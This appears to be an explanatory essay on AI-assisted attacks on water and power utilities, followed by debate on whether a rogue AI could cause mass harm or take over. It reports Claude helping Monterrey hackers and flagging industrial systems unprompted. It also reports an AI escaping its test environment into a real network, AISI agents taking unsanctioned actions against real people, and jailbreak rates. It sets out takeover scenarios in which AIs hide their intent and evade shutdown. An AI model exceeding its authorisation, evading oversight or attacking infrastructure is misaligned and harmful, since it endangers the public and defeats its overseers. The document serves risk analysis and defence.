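In a case from Mexico, AI supplied expertise that the attackers seem to have lacked. In January 2026, hackers broke into the office computers of Monterrey's water and drainage utility. They used Claude to write tools and make sense of the network, and it helped them recognise which systems were industrial, according to a Dragos investigation described in VPNCentral's *Hackers used Claude AI to identify OT systems*. Claw Times reports that Claude pointed out those systems without being asked. It also wrote a 17,000-line program for the hackers, and Dragos estimated that AI had cut days or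 weeks of such work to hours. The hackers did not get into the industrial systems.

In September 2026, researchers at Forescout reported testing Claude on a harder task. They had an attack that worked on one controller made by the German company WAGO, and they asked Claude to adapt it to a similar controller. The test took place in Forescout's own test environment, though some coverage linked it to that summer's attacks on American water utilities.

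Claude succeeded with a lot of help. Forescout's researchers had to steer it away from dead ends and explain parts of the controller's software. "The AI did not manage to construct the exploit entirely autonomously," Daniel dos Santos of Forescout told Cybersecurity Dive. The last stage took more than eight and a half hours and cost $536 in model fees. Once the attack worked, Claude wrote two harmless demonstrations of it within 12 minutes. The researchers then asked for something more capable, and one of Claude's attempts permanently disabled the controller.

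Forescout accepts that the same researcher might have done the first part faster and more cheaply without AI, and still had a working controller at the end. The agencies' claim about time and expertise, which this seems to contradict, was about a very different job. The hackers in the advisory used public information and attacked poorly protected controllers, while Forescout's team was adapting an attack to closed software on a device that gave little information when something went wrong. Forescout's team also used Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, which were no longer Anthropic's strongest models, so a current model might need less help.

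### Attack plans in a test

Frenos, a company that sells security testing for industrial systems, tested how well ten AI models could plan attacks on such systems. It ran nearly 17,000 tests, including 2,520 attempts to produce a complete plan (Sabin, 2026, *AI is getting better at hacking power, water systems*). The models received information about a possible target and had to work out the steps to reach a given objective, but they did not carry out the plans.

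| Models | Complete plans that succeeded |
|---|---|
| The three best | About 90% |
| Three others that Frenos considered to be at the frontier of AI ability | 17.9% to 31.9% |
| The best foreign open-weight model | 36.2% |
| The best American open-weight model | 5.2% |

Surprisingly, an *open-weight* model, which anybody can download and run on their own computers, did better than three models that Frenos ranked among the most advanced. Some of the advanced models may have refused to help, since their developers train them to turn down such requests, or they may have been worse at this task. Frenos did not name any of the models, so outsiders cannot check either explanation or repeat the tests.

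Frenos also has a commercial interest in the result, because alarmed utilities are potential customers. That is a reason to want an independent test, but the figures could still be right, and they may even be too low for the weaker models. Harry Thomas, a Frenos co-founder, told Sabin that the researchers had used a fairly simple setup and that better supporting software might have improved the results.

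An attack can fail even when the plan is good. In the water tower example, a model might correctly list every computer between the utility's office and the pump, but be stopped because someone changed a password last week. The models in the study also started with information that a real attacker would have to collect. But the people who attacked Ukraine's power companies spent months in the companies' networks before opening any breakers, and an AI that plans well could shorten that stage considerably.

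### Attacks that AI carried out unaided

The best evidence on unaided attacks comes from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models. It builds *cyber ranges*, which are simulated networks that a model can attack without affecting anyone outside the test. Results from three of these ranges show how quickly the models improved during 2026.

| Range | What it simulates | First models known to solve it |
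|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones | A small, weakly defended company network | Claude Mythos Preview, in 3 of 10 attempts |
| Cooling Tower | An industrial control system | A newer version of Claude Mythos Preview, in 3 of 10 attempts |
| Zero Energy | A company network with strong security | GPT-6 Astra in all 11 completed runs, and GPT-6.2 Astra in all 12 |

The Last Ones has 32 steps, from the first look at the network to full control of it. AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours to complete them. Claude Mythos Preview completed 22 steps on average when AISI tested it in April 2026.

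Cooling Tower is the range most relevant to a utility. The Decoder reported in April that the version of Mythos Preview that first finished The Last Ones could not complete Cooling Tower. A newer version solved it in 3 of 10 attempts. With so few attempts, the model's true success rate could be between about 7% and 65%, so the result shows that an AI can do this but not how reliably. The result predates the GPT-6 models, which would probably do better.

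Zero Energy simulates the office network of an invented company that does sensitive commercial research (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra Cracks the UK's Toughest Cyber Test in Five Hours*). Despite its name, it contains no power station. Experts spent five months building it with Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) and expected it to hold out for some time. They left no deliberate way in, so the models had to find their own. Both of OpenAI's Astra models did so in every completed run, while the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time, according to AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026). The fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50 in computing.

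The test was easier than a real attack in a few ways. No security team was watching the network, and a mistake in the setup gave the models a head start, as Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) points out. AISI had also switched off the safeguards that normally stop the models from helping with such attacks.

A criminal with an ordinary account would have to get past the model's safeguards. In OpenAI's own tests of such attempts, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. About one request in 12 to Astra still got through, although a person who keeps trying risks losing the account. The safeguards offer less protection against a misaligned model that attacks for reasons of its own, and anyone who runs an open-weight model can try to remove them. AISI found that two recent open-weight models were about as good at hacking as closed models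 released four to seven months earlier. It cautioned that this gap does not predict whether open-weight models will match the latest jumps in ability.

*GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the NCSC responded to the result by telling organisations to reassess their resilience now. This advice applies to utilities even though the test range had no industrial equipment, because the attackers who hit Ukraine's power grid in 2015 started in office computers.

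In October 2026, the consulting firm Booz Allen reported a test of AI agents on real equipment in its isolated laboratory. The agents met every objective in eight scenarios and moved physical equipment within minutes, according to Townsend (2026), *AI Agents Navigate Unfamiliar OT Systems and Move Equipment in Minutes*. They did not know the systems beforehand, and they adapted when something blocked them. They began with access to a device at the edge of the network and took just over 16 minutes to get from there to the industrial network, which is the figure in the title of Daws (2026), *Booz Allen tests reveal AI breached industrial controls in 16 minutes*.

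Of these tests, this one is the closest to what a householder might fear, because an AI's commands moved machinery. It took place in a laboratory belonging to Booz Allen, which sells security products. According to ExecutiveBiz, the company published a separate report on AI attackers alongside a new product that plants false clues to lead them away from important systems. But the test's result fits with that of AISI, which does not sell security products.

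AI has also attacked real organisations. In July 2026, an AI model escaped its test environment and broke into another organisation's working network. Booz Allen's *The Offensive Frontier* (2026) calls this the Hugging Face incident, after the company that hosts AI models for developers. AISI's agents also took "sustained, unsanctioned action directed at real people and organisations" during a routine test, according to AISI's summary.

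These incidents matter more for misalignment than the planned tests, because the models went beyond what people had authorised. The Hugging Face intrusion involved ordinary computer systems. No public report describes an AI moving equipment at a real utility without human direction. The Monterrey case came closest to a utility's controls, but people ran that attack.

### From a successful test to an injury

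An AI that gets into a utility's network still needs to know something about the plant before it could injure anyone. Office networks resemble one another, and language models have learned from a great deal of writing about them, but plants differ much more. An AI that read the PLC in the water tower example would find the numbers five and seven, but might find nothing to show that they were depths in metres or that the town had a second well.

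Insane Cyber's *From 120 Hours to 10 Minutes* reports a comment from someone at an AI company that a model has no eyes, ears or hands inside the plant. It adds that advice suited to an office network can be dangerous in a plant, so a model needs help to know what is normal there. But Brian Proctor, the head of Frenos, told CyberScoop that attackers who have mapped a controller's data know what normal looks like, and therefore "what an operator would fail to notice". The hackers in the American advisory were collecting that kind of information. If an AI could find years of a plant's records, it could also read them much faster than a person could.

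An attacker needs to know much less to cut off a water supply than to make it dangerous. The hackers who stopped the pump in Braham, Minnesota, probably didn't need to know how deep the tank was. To poison the water without anyone noticing, an attacker would need to know about the dosing pumps, the normal flow and the alarms.

AISI's simulated ranges have also had no defenders and no penalty for setting off alerts, so a model can trigger many alerts without losing its access. At a real plant, somebody may disconnect the network. Staff at the Polish heat plant began restoring their controllers while the attackers were still in the network.

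However, an attack with nobody watching is fairly realistic at a small water utility with two operators and no security staff. Even a larger company might miss a slow attack. Paul Shaver of the security company Armadin told Sabin that AI agents can already survey a network and analyse large amounts of data without necessarily triggering alerts. Thomas said that an AI doesn't need to eat or sleep and can keep looking for weaknesses for as long as somebody pays for the computing.

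The Siemens models that the advisory lists as targets include controllers made for safety systems. An AI still cannot change mechanical limits, such as the size of a dosing pump.

An AI also can't practise on a real plant as it can in a simulation, where testers can restart everything after a failed attempt. A mistake in a plant can stop the equipment and bring engineers to the site, as eventually happened at the Saudi refinery in 2017. Forescout's test ended with a dead controller for a similar reason. The lack of practice helps protect people from attacks that depend on precise control, such as quietly changing a chemical dose. It does little to prevent an outage, because a dead controller stops the pump until staff bypass it.

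Finally, the fault has to last long enough, or be dangerous enough, to hurt somebody, and none of the tests measured this. If an AI stops a town's pump in 16 minutes but a worker restarts it before the tank is empty, nobody is harmed. *When AI Leaves the Lab* (2026), published in June by the NCSC and DSIT, the British government's technology department, makes the more general point that tests in artificial environments give only a limited understanding of how AI performs in the real world.

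### What AI does for defenders

The same skills can help a utility find its weaknesses before an attacker does. In summer 2025, Anthropic ran a simulated attack with Claude Sonnet 4 as part of its work to make critical infrastructure more secure. When a tool the researchers had supplied stopped working, the model found another way to do the same job. In July 2026, AISI described using advanced models to look for security mistakes in its own research platform. The British government has also been trying such models in its cyber defence work.

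Several programmes now offer this kind of help to utilities. Anthropic's Critical Infrastructure Defense Program, which includes security companies such as Nozomi Networks, aims to help operators use AI safely. At the end of August, the White House launched Project Watershed 250, in which private security experts help water utilities protect their controls. Sabin reports that these and similar efforts are meant to lower the cost for organisations that lack staff and money. The programmes are too new for anyone to know how many attacks they will prevent.

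Forescout suggests using AI to sort through security warnings, examine the software in controllers and design ways to detect attacks. It wants people to keep making the decisions that affect safety, because the false leads and unsafe assumptions in its own test could also occur in defensive work. But it acknowledges that if attackers can run many automated attacks at once, a defence that waits for human approval at every step may be too slow. It therefore suggests that organisations decide in advance which responses to automate, within what limits, and how to reverse them.

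A utility that gives an AI control over its equipment also creates a new risk that the AI will take the wrong action. Forescout considers such a mistake by an authorised agent a more immediate danger than an agent independently deciding to attack a physical system. The controller in its test stopped working because Claude made a mistake while following instructions, and a defensive agent could do similar damage to a working pump.

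AI probably helps attackers more than defenders in this field. Both can use it to find a flaw quickly, but an attacker can use the flaw at once, while a utility often has to wait before it can install a fix. Utilities can reduce their internet exposure without AI, and Patrick Miller of the consultancy Ampyx Cyber argues that operators who can't install a fix within three days should concentrate on this because it is the one part of the timetable they control.

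## Whether harm through utilities could become a catastrophe

An AI that stops a town's pumps might hurt a few residents, but many warnings about AI concern the deaths of most people in a country or the world. Evidence that an AI could cause the first kind of harm does little to show that it could cause the second. Even the highest estimate of deaths from the 2021 blackout and storm in Texas is about one person in 30,000.

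To harm most of a population through its utilities, an attacker would have to shut down a great many sites at once, because engineers, tankers and generators can come from any region that still has power and water. Despite repairs, the outages would have to last until people ran out of stored water, food and fuel. The attacker would also have to keep up the attack while people unplugged cables, switched to manual operation and searched for the attacker.

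Outages last longer when an attacker stops more sites than repair teams can fix at once. Suppose a country has 50 repair teams, and each needs a day to get one site running again. If an attacker stops 100 sites, the teams finish in two days. If the attacker stops 5,000, some towns wait 100 days, even though each fault still takes a day to fix. The attacks on American water systems in July 2026 were much closer in scale to the 100-site example.

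The teams can also unplug each site from the network as they restore it, so that a remote attacker can't stop it again. To keep people without water for months, the attacker would then have to wreck equipment that is slow to replace, such as large transformers, or prevent the teams from working, for example by cutting off their fuel and phones. Garrett's claim that people would lose their way of life but survive is plausible for a two-day outage, but much less plausible for one that lasts all winter.

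### Lee's argument that a rogue AI would lack resources

The journalist Timothy B. Lee doubts that an AI could get that far. In his May 2023 Understanding AI article, *The AI safety debate is focusing on the wrong threats*, he argues that controlling the world takes manpower, infrastructure and natural resources, and that a rogue AI would start with none of them. His example is the atomic bomb. The physicist Leo Szilard realised in 1939 that such a bomb was possible, but he couldn't build one alone. Building it took tens of thousands of people and billions of dollars, and President Truman, not Szilard, decided how to use it.

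An AI might try to recruit people instead. Lee thinks it would need helpers who kept its secrets for months or years, and he finds it hard to imagine many people being that loyal to something they could never meet. The later charity experiment by Hackenburg and colleagues showed that AI can persuade people without meeting them, but giving away part of a pound is very different from keeping a secret for years.

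Lee also asked a security expert to name the most important attacks on physical facilities in the previous 15 years. The expert named Stuxnet, the 2015 blackout in Ukraine, and a 2021 ransomware attack that stopped the Colonial Pipeline from carrying petrol to the southeastern United States for a few days. Lee concludes that even if AI made such attacks 100 times more common and 10 times more damaging, they would be "a nuisance rather than an existential threat".

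Lee is probably right that these attacks would not threaten humanity's existence, but "nuisance" is too mild. A hundred times the past rate of three attacks in 15 years would be 20 a year. If one of them cut off two million homes for several days of severe cold, hundreds of people could die. Lee's figures also don't account for timing. Twenty attacks on the same day would be far more dangerous than 20 spread over a year, because the affected regions couldn't help each other.

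Lee proposes keeping people in control of the physical world. He favours air gaps and on-site workers for critical plants, and caution about self-driving cars, humanoid robots and military drones. He thinks this is easier than preventing hostile AI from existing, and it would also protect against criminals and foreign governments. *Hardening against AI takeover is difficult but we should try*, a later post on similar defences, argues that if people could stop a superintelligence whenever it tried to do harm, even an openly available one would no longer threaten humanity's existence. That condition would be very hard to meet, and most utilities have not yet met much easier ones.

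### Constantin's argument about learning from the physical world

Sarah Constantin gives a different reason for doubt in *Rethinking AI*. She believes that mastery of the physical world "must flow through interaction with the physical world". In her view, papers, manuals and diagrams leave out too much for an AI to invent things that work on the first try. She predicts, for example, that no drug will reach clinical trials without being tested first in a laboratory and then on animals.

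Attacks on industrial equipment have often gone wrong for this sort of reason, as in Kyiv in 2016 and in Forescout's test of Claude. But an attacker who can send a command to a pump and then read the flow meter is already interacting with the physical world, and stopping a machine takes less knowledge than inventing one. A few failed attempts at one well-staffed plant would probably alert somebody, but an AI with access to thousands of similar pumps could learn from a failure at one and try again at another.

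In 2023, Constantin assumed that nobody would put serious money into AI-trained robots, because they were harder to develop and more expensive than ordinary industrial ones. She has changed her mind since investors including Jeff Bezos, Nvidia, Microsoft and OpenAI put $675 million into one robot company, Figure AI. That investment makes her remaining argument less reassuring, because robots could give an AI the physical experience she thinks it needs.

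### RAND's study of extinction

Researchers at RAND, an American research organisation known for its work on nuclear strategy, examined whether AI could cause human extinction. Their 2025 report, *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, started from the hypothesis that nobody can describe a scenario in which AI is conclusively an extinction threat, which they then tried to disprove. In Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*, Michael Vermeer, who led the work, explains that a scientist, an engineer and a mathematician took three dangers often called existential and analysed how an AI might use each one to kill everybody. They assessed only whether it could succeed, leaving aside whether it would try.

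| Danger | Could an AI use it to kill everyone? | Reasons |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear war | Probably not | The world's 12,000 or so warheads could not reach everyone or irradiate all the usable farmland |
| Pandemic | Plausibly, but with great difficulty | A disease that killed 99.99% of people would leave more than 800,000, and some communities would isolate themselves |
| Climate change | Not with carbon dioxide, but possibly with much stronger greenhouse gases | The AI would have to arrange the production of a few hundred million tonnes of them and evade international monitoring |

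The team concluded that an AI would need four capabilities, and would fail if it lacked any of them:

- It would have to set itself the objective of causing extinction.
- It would need control of the physical systems that create the threat.
- It would have to persuade people to help, and hide its actions for long enough to succeed.
- It would have to keep working without people to support it.

Utility failure was not one of the three dangers. By the team's reasoning, it would be very unlikely to kill everyone, since people are adaptable and live all over the planet, and a few thousand survivors could eventually revive the species. But extinction is a much higher threshold than harm to most people, and even a disease that killed 99.99% of the population would not meet it. A utility failure could fall far short of extinction and still do serious harm to city residents who depend on mains water.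 The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* (2025) reports that the team considered extinction unlikely at present, but thought AI could cause considerable devastation if somebody programmed it to do so and gave it enough access to critical systems and the power to make decisions.

### Karnofsky's argument from numbers

Holden Karnofsky gives a reason to doubt Lee's claim that an AI would lack manpower. He compares AIs to a vast population of skilled people attacking from another planet through the internet alone. In Cold Takes, he calculates that several hundred million AI workers would be more than 1,000 times the staff of Google or Intel, and 5 to 10% of the world's working-age population. They could earn money and rent more computers to run more copies of themselves. He expects them to behave well most of the time while waiting for a chance to win, as people planning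 a revolution often do. Meanwhile, they would try to set up at least one "AI headquarters", a property where they could run servers and factories without anyone shutting them down.

Having that many workers would help most in attacking many sites at once. In *Artificial Intelligence and the Risk of Strategic Cyberattack*, Sulmeyer (2026) argues that cyberattacks have rarely had broad and lasting effects mainly because attackers lacked enough experts, and that AI will ease this shortage. He names two other obstacles, the difficulty of predicting what an attack will do and governments' complicated rules for secret information. He does not expect AI to change all three equally.

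But more AI workers would not make a dosing pump bigger or stop an engineer from closing a circuit breaker by hand. Karnofsky also sets aside the question of why AIs would attack people, and assumes that they would cooperate with each other. If most of them stayed loyal to their owners, defenders would have an enormous workforce too. Karnofsky replies that this balance of power fails if AIs around the world coordinate against people, which is true but doesn't show that they are likely to do so.

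### *Stuxnet, not Skynet*

A 2023 LessWrong post, *Stuxnet, not Skynet*, describes how an AI might acquire the physical resources that Lee says it would lack. Skynet is the AI that fights humanity in the *Terminator* films. The post expects something duller, with ordinary drones, robots, cyberattacks and diseases in place of exotic inventions. Its scenario goes roughly like this:

1. A company relies on an AI for advice, and the AI gradually takes control of the company without anyone noticing.
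2. The AI secretly puts copies of itself into the best systems of rival companies and countries.
3. It persuades a company to build useful robots, which spread because they are profitable.
4. Within a few years, the rival powers depend on robots for their economies and armed forces, and people know only what the AI shows them on their screens.
5. The AI kills people with weapons that it already controls.

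In this account, the AI would have to automate the economy before killing people, so that the power stations and factories could run without human workers, and automation would be the harder step. Lee would agree that automation has to come first, but he expects it to take decades and thinks people would have plenty of time to change course. According to the post, people would welcome the robots instead.

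The post supports its case mainly with comparisons, such as the Spanish conquest of the Aztecs and the decline of chimpanzees, and it assumes an AI vastly more capable than people. One commenter says such sketches are not forecasts, because they often rest on assumptions that almost nobody expects to hold. The post is therefore better evidence that a takeover wouldn't need exotic technology than that a takeover is likely.

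Another commenter instead argues that the post "concedes the entire argument that we should regulate uses not intelligence per-se". The AI in the scenario does its damage with robot factories, drones and laboratories, and the commenter argues that it can never reach the final step if people keep control of such dangerous equipment. The commenter accepts that this defence would fail if AI could always talk people into giving up control, if nobody could identify the dangerous equipment in advance, or if every AI joined in against humanity.

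Identifying the equipment is harder for utilities than for weapons. A government can license laboratories that handle dangerous viruses, but water pumps are far more numerous and are dangerous mainly when they stop. Useful rules would have to cover how utilities connect their pumps and whether staff can run them by hand. The comment makes a good case for such rules. But it doesn't show that limits on AI itself are unnecessary, because a utility may need years to protect its equipment and a more capable AI could arrive sooner.

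### Whether people could simply disconnect

Lee's approach depends on people being able to take back control. Switching off the AI is simplest if it runs in one place. Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026) reports that companies can turn off individual servers, but that very powerful AI systems run across many computers and have no single off switch. Companies are therefore trying layers of defences that detect suspicious behaviour, stop the AI and shut down the computing it needs. After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI set itself the goal of "fully autonomous shutdown procedures for severe issues", though a company can do this only on its own computers.

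RAND tested the other option, disconnecting the machines under attack, in four exercises in 2025. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes how 50 players, about a third of them current or former US officials, played the president's security advisers. In the scenario, a cyberattack hit water and power systems, robots, drones and self-driving vehicles, and 26 people died in Los Angeles. A week later, the players learned that uncontrolled AI agents were responsible and were spreading around the world.

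Players in every exercise wanted to shut machines down, but they didn't know which ones were most at risk, whether the government was able to shut them down, or how a shutdown would affect the public. Private companies own most of these machines, and foreign manufacturers may have made many of the robots. The players also struggled because they didn't know at first who the attacker was. If it was China, they wanted to prepare for war, but if it was a rogue AI, they wanted China's help to lock down networks.

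RAND invented the attack, so the exercises can't show whether an AI could carry it out. They are better evidence that the United States was poorly prepared to disconnect its equipment in 2025. The players wanted a list of vulnerable infrastructure to unplug, but had only the government's broad categories of critical infrastructure to start from. Some suggested building physical shutdown switches into machines, since an attacker might disable a software switch.

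Shutting down the whole internet would be even harder. Vermeer (2025), in *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI*, concludes that a global shutdown would probably be incomplete, because the internet has many alternative routes and no single organisation controls them all. It would also disrupt industrial controls, finance, public safety and traffic control. The AI would still be on the computers it had reached, and people would have to remove it without the internet to coordinate their work. Vermeer suggests that if authorities can identify specific targets, cutting power to a group of data centres would probably be better than a drastic global measure.

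Disconnecting is much more disruptive for some services than for others. A water utility that unplugs its remote links mostly has to pay people to visit the pumps, but a hospital that unplugs its computers may harm its patients much as a ransomware attack would. A government that disconnected everything at once could therefore cause some of the harm it was trying to prevent. Disconnection works best when a utility has practised running without its network and can decide for itself when to unplug.

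### The AI's own need for power and repairs

An AI that caused a long blackout might also shut itself down. Understanding AI describes electricity and phone networks as services that seem automatic only because a large staff constantly fixes what breaks. Lee expects that if everyone at Google, Amazon, AT&T and Verizon died, the internet would quickly stop working, and so would any AI connected to it. An AI that wanted to keep running would therefore have a reason to spare the grid, and the people who maintain it, until machines could do that work.

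That reason applies only to an AI that wants to survive and plans far enough ahead. A person who uses an AI to attack a power company doesn't need the AI to keep running afterwards, and an AI that stops a turbine by mistake isn't considering its own future.

The AI's dependence also protects the world as a whole better than it protects any one country. If copies of an AI were running on several continents, they could survive the loss of one national grid. Many data centres have backup generators, so even a local blackout might not stop an AI at once. A commenter on *Stuxnet, not Skynet* argues that an AI could do without people before it had automated everything, because it could concentrate on computers, transport, mining and weapons, and ignore food and medicine.

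A blackout would also alert people to the danger. Another commenter asked whether an AI could deny the armed forces petrol and electricity, and someone replied that this would start the conflict immediately. An AI that still needed human workers would do better to avoid an obvious attack, which fits Karnofsky's expectation that hostile AIs would mostly behave well while they waited. If he is right, a long period without attacks would be only weak evidence that an AI was harmless.

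As long as the AI depends on people to supply its power and replace its servers, it has a reason for restraint, and people can stop it by refusing to do that work. Robots that could do the work would remove both constraints.

### How robots change both points

Factories had a record 5 million industrial robots in operation in 2025, 9% more than the year before, according to the International Federation of Robotics' *Five Million Robots now Operate in Factories Globally*. That is about one for every 700 workers worldwide. Lee wrote in 2023 that most robots do one job in one factory, and that few if any could repair a power line or replace a failing server.

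Humanoid robots could eventually do a wider range of jobs, because most equipment is designed for human workers. Estimates of humanoid shipments in the first half of 2026 vary widely. ChinaTechNews' *Humanoid Robot Shipments Surge in China* (2026) gives worldwide counts of 19,100 and more than 22,000, and a Chinese industry group's count of more than 30,000 from Chinese companies alone. Tao and Zhang (2026), in *China's H1 humanoid robot shipments top 40,000 units*, report a higher count from another Chinese group. They also show a humanoid demonstrating an inspection of a power facility, though inspecting equipment is much easier than repairing it.

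Even 40,000 humanoids would be less than 1% of the number of industrial robots, but the count of 22,000 was nearly four times the count a year earlier. If shipments kept quadrupling every year, the total would pass 5 million humanoids in about 2030. Growth that fast seldom lasts, and robots that can walk around a trade fair may still be unable to repair a transformer. Even so, Lee's estimate that robots might do a large share of physical work "in a few decades" now looks too slow.

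According to *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), if AI reached human level and robots became skilled enough to replace most workers, machines could extract materials, build power stations and more robots, and make the chips to train the AI that controls them. The main barriers are teaching robots to move as flexibly as people and making them cheaply. People would have to help build the first robots, but AI could speed up the change by designing the robots and managing the human workers. An AI with access to such an economy would no longer need to protect the human workforce.

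Robots are likely to become dangerous before they can maintain a power grid, because running someone over takes much less skill than replacing a transformer. A RAND paper on robots and advanced AI raises the possibility that millions of robots could be "a software update away" from serving a hostile AI. According to the paper, the benefits of robots should still outweigh the risks in most settings, and existing security practices could reduce those risks if companies applied them properly, which Yarbo did not do with its mowers.

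More robots would also mean more machines to disconnect in an emergency, including some that repair crews and hospitals rely on. Robots could let an AI operate objects that have no receiver and would otherwise be out of its reach. An AI with only network access can't start a petrol mower directly, but it could if it took over a humanoid robot with hands good enough to pull the starter cord.
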